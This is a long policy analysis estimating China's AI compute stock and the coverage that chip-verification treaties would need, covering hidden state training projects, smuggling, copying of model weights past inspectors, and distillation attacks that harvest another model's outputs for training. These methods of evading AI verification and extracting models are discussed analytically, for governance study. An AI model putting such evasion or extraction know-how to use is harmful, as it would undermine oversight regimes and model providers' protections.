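Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% domestic Ascends. Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad, would supply the rest.

A B300 equals about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or nearly seven counting its faster 4-bit mode. The forecast therefore implied between 480,000 and 1.3 million H200s, and between 200,000 and 540,000 H100e from Huawei.

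Grunewald's forecast was further off for the H200s. Washington permitted sales, but the chips stored in Hong Kong, about 600,000 of them, had still not reached the mainland by early November. If Beijing lets them in, Grunewald's figure could still prove about right for the number China bought. Huawei seems to have produced more than the forecast allowed under either conversion. Grunewald had expected the HBM shortage to limit Huawei's output, but the 950PR largely avoided that shortage.

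The growth in China's compute was worse for verification than the forecast suggested, because more of it came from domestic chips and less from imports that a seller could have made verifiable.

### Why H100e can overstate domestic chips

H100e compares chips by peak speed, but no chip reaches its peak in real work. The share it reaches, called utilisation, depends heavily on software. In tests of one Nvidia system cited by Epoch AI, changing only the program that ran the model raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) per second. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

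Large training runs widen the difference because thousands of chips must exchange results as they work. Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026. In a system that large, data travelling between distant chips shares connections that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements that show how much this slows the work.

DeepSeek's later plans are consistent with this. TechNode (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The installation schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

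Some evidence suggests that domestic chips can train large models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. An inspector shouldn't conclude from one developer's failure that a state will never train on its own chips.

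H100e understates the usefulness of these chips for some work. How quickly a chip writes out an answer depends more on how fast it reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM count as 120,000 H100e by arithmetic speed, but as about 300,000 by memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 also has high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, yet according to ChinaTalk the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for inference.

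### A ledger for China

Epoch AI puts China's smuggled chips at 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips to Epoch AI's figure for smuggled ones also gives about 2 million. Including Huawei's output for 2026 raises the total to about 2.9 million.

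| H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports to the end of 2025 | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Domestic chips to the end of 2025 | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips to the end of 2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 500,000 | 880,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Total | 1,745,000 | 2,904,000 | 4,670,000 |

The ranges for earlier years are the 90% intervals from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI. For Huawei in 2026, the low figure counts only chips with Chinese memory, and the high figure is 6% of Nvidia's output.

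Huawei's output already includes the chips at Horinger and Ulanqab and the chips built with smuggled memory, so adding either group to the total would count it twice. Chips built with smuggled memory are separate from smuggled Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's own total of 2.8 million H100e doesn't confirm the 2.9 million here, because it covers an earlier date and includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without those, it is 1.8 million.

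The ledger also leaves out chips that smaller Chinese makers and smugglers might add in 2026. The smaller makers might contribute 220,000 H100e, and smuggling another 480,000 if it continued at the median rate for 2025. Some old chips have stopped working, but a 5% loss would remove only about 100,000 from the stock at the end of 2025. Scrapping every A100 that China bought legally before the October 2022 controls would remove 62,000. With these changes, the central total would be about 3.5 million, and releasing the H200s in Hong Kong without verification would raise it to 4.1 million.

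Chinese official figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection of 1,037 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision for the end of 2025. An exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, so this is about 1.05 million H100e. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech giving 1,590 exaFLOPS for the same date, or 1.6 million H100e if the precision is the same. Official counts may well miss smuggled chips, and without those chips the ledger's total is 1.36 million H100e, between the two official figures.

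The newest outside check is an October 2026 estimate, reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips* and based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI had counted worldwide by the end of 2025 would again be 2 million. The world's stock has grown quickly since then, and if it had reached 30 million by the middle of 2026, China's share would be 3 million, somewhat more than the central ledger would show at that point.

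### Coverage with a million verified imports

Suppose China now imports 1 million H100e of chips with verification features and agrees to let outsiders check them. The amount is realistic, since IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the US rule of January 2026 could allow up to a million chips of the H200's class. Coverage would be

1 ÷ (1 + 2.9) = 26%.

It would be 36% with the low total and 18% with the high one. These are extreme cases, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Changing one input at a time shows which matters most.

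| Input | Coverage with the low value | Coverage with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips to the end of 2025 | 28% | 21% |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 28% | 23% |
| Domestic chips to the end of 2025 | 28% | 24% |
| Legal imports to the end of 2025 | 26% | 25% |

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty, and nearly all of its range lies above the central estimate. An inspector would learn more about how low coverage could be from better evidence on smuggled chips than from a more exact count of Huawei's. The additions in 2026 also lower coverage. It is 22% with the fuller total of 3.5 million, and unverified H200s from Hong Kong would reduce it to 20%.

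Adjusting for real performance would instead raise the coverage estimate. If domestic chips did only half the work their ratings suggest, the unverified compute in the central case would be worth about 2 million H100e, and coverage would be 33%. This adjustment is reasonable for large training runs, where Huawei's software is weakest. It would be a mistake for inference, and risky for any claim about what the state could do in a few years, because better software can speed up chips that are already installed.

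The size of the sale affects coverage more than any of these. Coverage would be 6% with 200,000 verified chips instead of a million, and 51% with 3 million, though a sale of 3 million would also double the country's total computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

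## Calculating how much unverified compute is too much

Whether 26% coverage is enough depends on what the state could do with the other 74%. If the aim is to rule out a threshold run, the unverified chips must be too few to complete one. The maximum number of unverified chips that meets this condition is easy to calculate, and for China it is well below the lowest estimate of the number China already has.

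### The tolerable remainder

Let *F* be the threshold in FLOP, *s* the number of FLOP that one H100e completes per second in practice, and *T* the time available in seconds. A remainder of *U* unverified H100e can complete *UsT* FLOP, so it can't reach the threshold if

*U* < *F* / (*sT*).

The right-hand side is the tolerable remainder. If the state has *K* H100e in total, its coverage is 1 − *U*/*K*, which must therefore exceed

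1 − *F* / (*sTK*).

At 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, *s* is 4 × 10^14, so one H100e completes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The table applies this to three thresholds. A stock of 2 million H100e is roughly what China had at the end of 2025, and 2.9 million is the central estimate that includes Huawei's output for 2026.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Tolerable remainder (H100e) | Coverage needed with 2 million H100e | Coverage needed with 2.9 million H100e |
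|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 99.986% | 99.990% |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 92.8% | 95.0% |

China's smuggled chips would exceed all of these thresholds, even if inspectors could check every other chip in the country. The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 290,000 H100e, which is twice the tolerable amount of unverified compute for the largest run in the table and ten times the tolerable amount for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

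An inspector can also use the formula to rule out some runs today, without any verification. If all 2.9 million H100e are unverified, China could complete at most about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, so it lacks the chips for a larger run in that time. Any smaller run is possible in theory, although in practice nobody could train one model at 40% utilisation on millions of scattered chips of a dozen different types.

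### Choosing the threshold

The 10^24 figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

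This ban would cover models that already exist. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They add that the parties could change the threshold later.

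Such a low threshold leaves almost no room for unverified chips. The draft puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 290 needed for a forbidden run would have cost about $9 million, which a university or mid-sized company could afford. The draft therefore bans clusters of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. One cluster of 16 H100e would need almost five years to complete 10^24 FLOP, but 18 such clusters working together could do it in about 100 days.

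A threshold of 10^26 allows a remainder 100 times as large. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above this size. Negotiators may be tempted to pick a threshold that their verification system can support, even though a run just below it may not be safe. The resulting treaty could verify the absence of enormous runs and still permit every run that worries its parties.

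### Time, speed and stock

The other inputs are also uncertain. The table below changes one at a time for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Assumption | Tolerable remainder (H100e) | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 40% utilisation, stock of 2 million | 29,000 | 98.6% |
| One year instead of 100 days | 7,900 | 99.6% |
| Five years | 1,600 | 99.92% |
| 20% utilisation | 58,000 | 97.1% |
| 60% utilisation | 19,000 | 99.0% |
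| 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers | 11,600 | 99.4% |
| Stock of 1 million | 29,000 | 97.1% |
| Stock of 4.7 million | 29,000 | 99.4% |

Time matters most, and the cheating state controls it. Commercial developers finish a run in months because their competitors would otherwise overtake them. A state with a hidden cluster may be willing to wait, so *T* should be the time before outsiders would discover the cluster and act. Wear limits the cluster's total work, however long the agreement lasts. If chips fail at a steady rate, last five years on average and are not replaced, the cluster can never do more work than it would in five years with no failures. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the tolerable remainder would therefore never fall below about 1,600 H100e.

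An inspector should also assume that the chips run fast. The 40% figure applies to 16-bit arithmetic, but developers can now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation at 8 bits when estimating the cost of training runs. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100e could complete about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100e, more than three times the speed in the first row. At that speed, the tolerable remainder would fall to about 9,000.

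More unverified compute would be tolerable if a state couldn't link its scattered clusters for a single run, but China is working on links of some kind. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes China's National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, as the country's most ambitious attempt to pool computing power, much as an electrical grid pools electricity. The network makes it risky to assume that China's clusters will stay separate. It doesn't prove that China could combine them for a threshold run, because sending separate jobs to whichever site has spare chips is much easier than training one model across many sites.

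A country with more chips must have a larger share of them verified, but the amount of unverified compute that can be tolerated stays the same. A treaty would therefore do better to limit unverified compute in H100e than to require a percentage. Either way, inspectors need an accurate count. To support a claim about 10^26 FLOP in a country with 2 million H100e, they would have to know the unverified total to within 29,000 H100e, but the 90% interval for smuggled chips alone is about 1.3 million wide.

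### Why selling more verified chips doesn't solve the problem

An exporter could raise coverage by selling the country more verified chips. With 2.9 million H100e unverified, 95% coverage would take about 55 million verified H100e, more than twice Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. The country would still have its 2.9 million unverified H100e, enough for a run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

Each sale also raises the coverage needed, because it increases the total stock. This table shows the effect for a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

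| Verified chips (H100e) | Actual coverage | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.0% |
| 1 million | 26% | 96.3% |
| 10 million | 78% | 98.9% |
| 55 million | 95% | 99.75% |

Importing more verified chips narrows the gap between actual and needed coverage but never closes it. Actual coverage is 1 − *U*/*K* and needed coverage is 1 − *F*/(*sTK*), so actual coverage can exceed needed coverage only if *U* is below *F*/(*sT*), regardless of the number of verified chips. A deal that set a coverage target would thus reward the buyer for importing more chips without requiring it to give up any unverified ones, and displacement could leave it with more domestic chips free for sensitive work.

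Sales can help only if they reduce the unverified stock itself, for instance because the buyer hands over old chips in exchange.

### Judging the remainder by relative advantage

Under a threshold, a hidden run counts as equally dangerous whatever everyone else is doing. An alternative is to ask whether the hidden chips would let their owner build dangerous AI before others could respond. *AI 2040: Plan A* uses this standard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to trace existing chips, move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and control the supply of new ones. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

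The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, against competent American enforcement. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, not counting the chance that someone discovers the project later. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project with about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half for AI research.

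The 200 million figure is a forecast for the start of 2029. *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to the same group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, projected 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027, growing by a factor of 2.25 each year. At that rate, the total would reach 225 million by December 2028.

With half a million H100e, the hidden project could complete 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, 17 times a threshold of 10^26. Judged by that threshold, verification would have failed badly. Plan A can tolerate a hidden project of this size because it expects the project to progress slowly compared with the legal ones.

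### Shares of world compute and shares of China's

Readers can be falsely reassured if they mistake a percentage of the world's compute for a percentage of one country's. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, makes this mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that the authors expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, then concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. But the supplement's range is a share of world compute, and China holds only a small part of that.

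Plan A puts China's share before the deal at 8%, against 80% for the United States, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson. If the hidden chips are a fraction *h* of the world's stock and the country holds a fraction *w*, the country's coverage is at most

1 − *h*/*w*.

If the world had 200 million H100e, China would have about 16 million. The table assumes that all the hidden chips come from that stock and that inspectors can check the rest.

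| Hidden share of world compute | Hidden chips (H100e) | Coverage of China's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 98.75% |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 96.9% |
| 0.75% | 1,500,000 | 90.6% |
| 1.4% | 2,800,000 | 82.5% |

At the top of the range, China would be hiding more than a sixth of its chips. If the United States hid the same amount, 1.4% of world compute, about 98% of American compute would still be verified.

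The table also shows that present conditions are far from those Plan A assumes. China's chips, all of them unverified, make up about 10% of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022, seven times the top of the plan's range. A government that has only put location checks on some exports therefore cannot rely on the plan's tolerance for a small hidden project.

### How long a hidden project would need

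Alexander writes that, by the authors' calculations, a dangerous hidden project is more than ten years away. One of them wrote in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also have trouble staying hidden, and monitoring would make it hard to use the legal AI systems for forbidden research. The author estimated a roughly 10% chance that the project would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly erode by then.

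These figures come from a model with many uncertain inputs, and the authors say their own team had conflicting intuitions about covert projects. A much simpler calculation shows which input deserves the most attention. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^30 FLOP of experiments and training with today's methods, a figure chosen only for illustration. Half a million H100e complete about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so without better methods the project would take almost 160 years. If the compute needed falls steadily by a factor *g* each year, the time in years drops to

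ln(1 + 159 ln *g*) / ln *g*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years with 500,000 H100e | Years with 250,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| 3 times | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 times | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Halving the number of hidden chips delays the project by four months to two years. Slowing the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold delays it by more than five years. The claim that a hidden project would need a decade or more therefore depends heavily on keeping better algorithms away from it.

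### How better algorithms shrink the tolerable remainder

Better algorithms also make a fixed FLOP threshold go out of date. To keep preventing the same capability, an agreement would have to divide its threshold by *g* each year. After *n* years, the tolerable remainder would be

*F* / (*sTgⁿ*).

For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the remainder starts at 29,000 H100e and shrinks as follows.

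| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14,500 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| 3 times | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 10 times | 2,900 | 290 | 29 |
| 50 times | 580 | 12 | Less than 1 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, the coverage needed for a stock of 2 million H100e would rise from 98.6% to 99.95% in three years. A state with 10,000 unverified H100e would start well below the 145,000 needed for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But those 10,000 would be enough to train an equally capable model after about two and a half years, or after 14 months if the compute needed fell tenfold each year.

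Algorithmic progress is probably faster than threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three earlier estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. But in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an article for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho, who led the 2024 study behind the usual threefold figure, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can reveal a long trend. A critic has argued that one of Ho's papers may overstate the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

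A hidden project may improve faster than the leading developers because it can copy others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, depending on how one averages the trends at different capability levels. It forecasts a fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

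Part of that speed comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A state's hidden project could also use distillation if it had access to a strong legal model. If an agreement stopped the leading models from improving, though, these gains should slow, because developers would eventually have no better models to copy.

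### Whether an agreement can slow algorithms down

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts chips as well as research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Plan A instead lets companies research new algorithms but requires them to publish the results, and a joint body decides which algorithms they may use. Plan A expects companies to invest less in ideas that their competitors will get for free.

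Publication would also give the results to a hidden project. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic said the plan should instead stop researchers from sharing discoveries, because someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on large data centres would then no longer matter. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if the US and Chinese governments both secretly knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

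The main proposed answer to leaks is to let legal AI improve mostly through more chips, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. That argument holds only if regulators can hold algorithms back. Another critic doubted that they could slow progress by more than half, since companies would disguise improvements as minor product changes and officials would take months to respond. If the compute needed now falls tenfold a year, progress at half the pace would still reduce it about 3.2-fold a year, which is faster than the threefold row in both tables.

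Supporters of the plan also argue that many improvements help only large projects. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a run of 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25. Ho describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Estimates for today's large models extend that trend far beyond the range the researchers tested.

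If the pattern holds, it protects against small amounts of unverified compute, because a group with 290 H100e would gain little from methods that work best on huge clusters. The pattern offers much less protection against the project in Plan A, since 500,000 H100e could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours.

An algorithmic breakthrough could invalidate all of these estimates. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, close to the peak speed of a single H100, so a few hundred thousand chips might be ample for an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do. When a commenter under Mowshowitz's post asked whether the plan's model allowed for this, an author replied that sudden leaps requiring little compute were historically rare, and that researchers had long had the chance to find a brain-like design but had not succeeded. This reasonably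 supports a low probability of a breakthrough in any one year, but it gives less assurance over a decade or more.

### When the legal chips become the danger

Under Plan A's standard, additional legal chips make a hidden project less threatening. If the world's stock grew a hundredfold while the project stayed at 500,000 H100e, the project's share would fall from 0.25% to 0.0025%. Under a FLOP threshold, adding verified chips would leave the problem unchanged.

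Davidson argues that the extra chips would create a larger danger if the deal broke down. In the scenario, legal compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. At that rate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the extra chips if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. A state that broke the deal could also start using every published algorithm that the joint body had banned.

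The plan aims to make a breach self-defeating. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them, and the chips would stop working without regular messages from the rival government. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a breach and destroy the chips within days, or that they would choose to. A country that retaliated would expect to lose its own data centres. The objection is hard to dismiss because the plan includes an estimate that the deal has a 50% chance of failing.

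Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting software improve slowly. The critique concedes that software is more likely than hardware to leak to hidden projects. It suggests tightening security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on the chips a hidden project would have.

One participant in the discussion of the announcement went further and proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips. A co-author replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage in Plan A, but might give it a large one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. By 2040, such a project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. Its chips would then do the work of 1 million to 10 million chips running 2030 algorithms, while nobody else would have a large cluster. The participant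 put the chance that spies would find the project at more than 70%, and expected most of its chips to wear out within about five years.

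## Checking what passes from verified chips to unverified ones

A state can keep verified and unverified chips in separate buildings, but it's much harder to separate what they produce. A company could train a model on verified chips, under full inspection and without breaking any rules, and an army could then run a copy on domestic chips. A transfer like this makes the chips a state already has more useful, whereas displacement frees chips for sensitive work. The state can also pass on the model's outputs, research findings and staff experience.

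### Model weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them has the model's full capabilities without paying for the training, and can adapt the model immediately, as Mahmood (2026) points out in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee on behalf of an advocacy group.

An inspector who relied on chip checks would probably miss the copying of model weights from verified chips to unverified ones. The verified chips haven't moved, so a location check finds nothing, and copying a file takes almost none of the arithmetic that a workload check measures. If the developer declared the training run, the inspector may have a digital fingerprint of the weights, but can use it to recognise a copy only on machines open to inspection. Equipment that monitors a data centre's outgoing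 traffic is more likely to catch the transfer.

Developers publish the weights of many Chinese models, so a military buyer can download such an "open-weight" model and run it on its own equipment without any secret transfer to catch.

An agreement that only bans large training runs wouldn't forbid any of this, since a legally trained model stays legal wherever it runs. Negotiators could require developers to keep the weights of their most capable models inside inspected data centres. China would then have to stop publishing those models, and inspectors would still struggle to prove that no copy had left.

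### How many chips a finished model needs

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. For each token of text it reads or writes, a model does about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter in use. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion, so it needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token.

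Suppose a state has 1,000 domestic chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, and they reach only 10% of that peak. Together they complete 10^17 FLOP per second, which gives

10^17 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 1.35 million tokens per second,

or about 117 billion tokens a day. The chips amount to 1,000 H100e, while Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000. The table applies the same rate, about 1,350 tokens per second for each chip, to three invented workloads.

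| Workload | Tokens per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million queries a day, each taking 10,000 tokens | 116,000 | 86 |
| 10,000 analysts, each using 20 tokens per second without a break | 200,000 | 150 |
| 1 million AI agents, each using 50 tokens per second | 50 million | 37,000 |

The estimate counts only arithmetic and ignores memory limits. The chips must store all 671 billion of V3's parameters. At one byte each, a single copy takes 671 gigabytes, which requires at least six chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each. The chips also have to read the parameters before using them. If each of the six reads 3 terabytes per second, together they can read the 37 gigabytes needed for one token about 490 times a second, although their arithmetic speed would allow 8,100 tokens a second. They can approach the higher figure only by handling many requests at once, so that each read serves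 several of them. The estimate also leaves out the extra arithmetic for long documents, delays while chips exchange data, and breakdowns. If all this held the chips to 1% of their peak, every number in the last column would be ten times as large.

Even then, the first two workloads would need at most about 1,500 chips. Many military uses therefore need few chips once a model exists.

Domestic chips can already run inference. Huawei's cloud service began offering DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips in February 2025, and DeepSeek plans to install Ascends in Inner Mongolia for inference too.

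### Military use of commercial Chinese models

Purchase notices show that China's military wants commercial models for its own closed networks. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which collected these notices:

- In October 2024, the military sought GLM models from the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, for an office network.
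- In January 2026, it sought servers for a command information system that could support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May, it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents. DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models all had to work on an internal network without internet access.
- In July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking computer systems, and DeepSeek or Qwen for medical records.

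The notices are good evidence of what the military wanted to buy, but they don't prove that any unit received or used the systems. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters, but had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit.

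Research papers provide firmer evidence of adaptation. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes a June 2024 study by researchers from the Academy of Military Science and civilian universities. They adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to analyse public information for military intelligence. They thought existing language models made up too many facts to be used directly. Haver judges it "very likely" that the PLA and defence companies have adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work.

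The evidence of routine use is weaker. Haver calls it "likely" that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence, but this rests on a contractor's claim to have supplied it, and Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. Haver also leaves open how widely the PLA will adopt such tools and how well they will work. A separate CNAS (2026) assessment of seven Chinese developers found that their systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, but this finding concerns what the models can do, regardless of who uses them.

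Checks on the chips used to train DeepSeek's V3 would have revealed little about such uses. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek says it trained the model on Nvidia H800s, which China could buy legally until October 2023. CSIS finds the claim plausible because many of DeepSeek's methods suit the H800's slow connections between chips. If those H800s had carried verification features, an inspector would have correctly seen a commercial company training a commercial model, but would have had no warning that the military would later seek DeepSeek's models for a cyber range.

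### Outputs used as training data

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, requires only a large collection of the other model's answers, not access to its weights.

Chip checks can't distinguish an answer that a customer reads from one that becomes training data, because the chip does the same arithmetic for both. The company running the model is better able to tell them apart, since it receives the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists huge numbers of repetitive requests aimed at a few valuable skills among the signs that answers are being collected for training. An inspector would therefore need the company's customer records, or at least its cooperation.

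The training itself can be small. Suppose a developer has 16 million answers, averaging 2,000 tokens with their questions, or 32 billion tokens in total. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter in use for each token, so one pass through the data with a model like V3 would take

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

The 1,000 domestic chips in the inference example would need about 20 hours. This assumes that the developer starts with a capable model and that the chips' memory can handle the training. It also excludes reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks), which can take much more computing. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. That may be true for developers trying to match the best models, but a military laboratory that wants a small, specialised model could need far less computing power.

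Most agreements discussed so far would allow this training. If the parties counted it as a separate run, it would fall below the 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The parties could bring it under the rules by adding it to the computing already spent on the starting model. An agreement could also ban the use of certain outputs as training data, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing this on chips they can't see.

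### Documented distillation by military researchers

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model meant to run entirely within military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media.

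The researchers described this work themselves, so they almost certainly did it. But papers describe experiments, and both American models were modest by the standards of 2026. In some of the other papers, researchers used distillation only to shrink a model. In one, the PLA's National University of Defence Technology made an image-processing model small enough to run on a drone, without a data centre. The model could support navigation and targeting after the drone lost contact with its operators.

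### Accusations against Chinese AI companies

The larger dispute is about whether leading Chinese companies built their commercial models this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of more than 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its Claude models, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Mahmood, OpenAI made similar accusations that month.

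Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions for such extraction, and the White House released a memo on it the next day. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

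China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Moonshot denied a separate US allegation that it had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models.

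The accusations are detailed and come from several sources, but they remain unproven. Anthropic relied largely on its own records, competes with the companies it accused, and supports export controls against China. In its reply, the commerce ministry rejected the charge of "industrial-scale" extraction but defended the practice itself.

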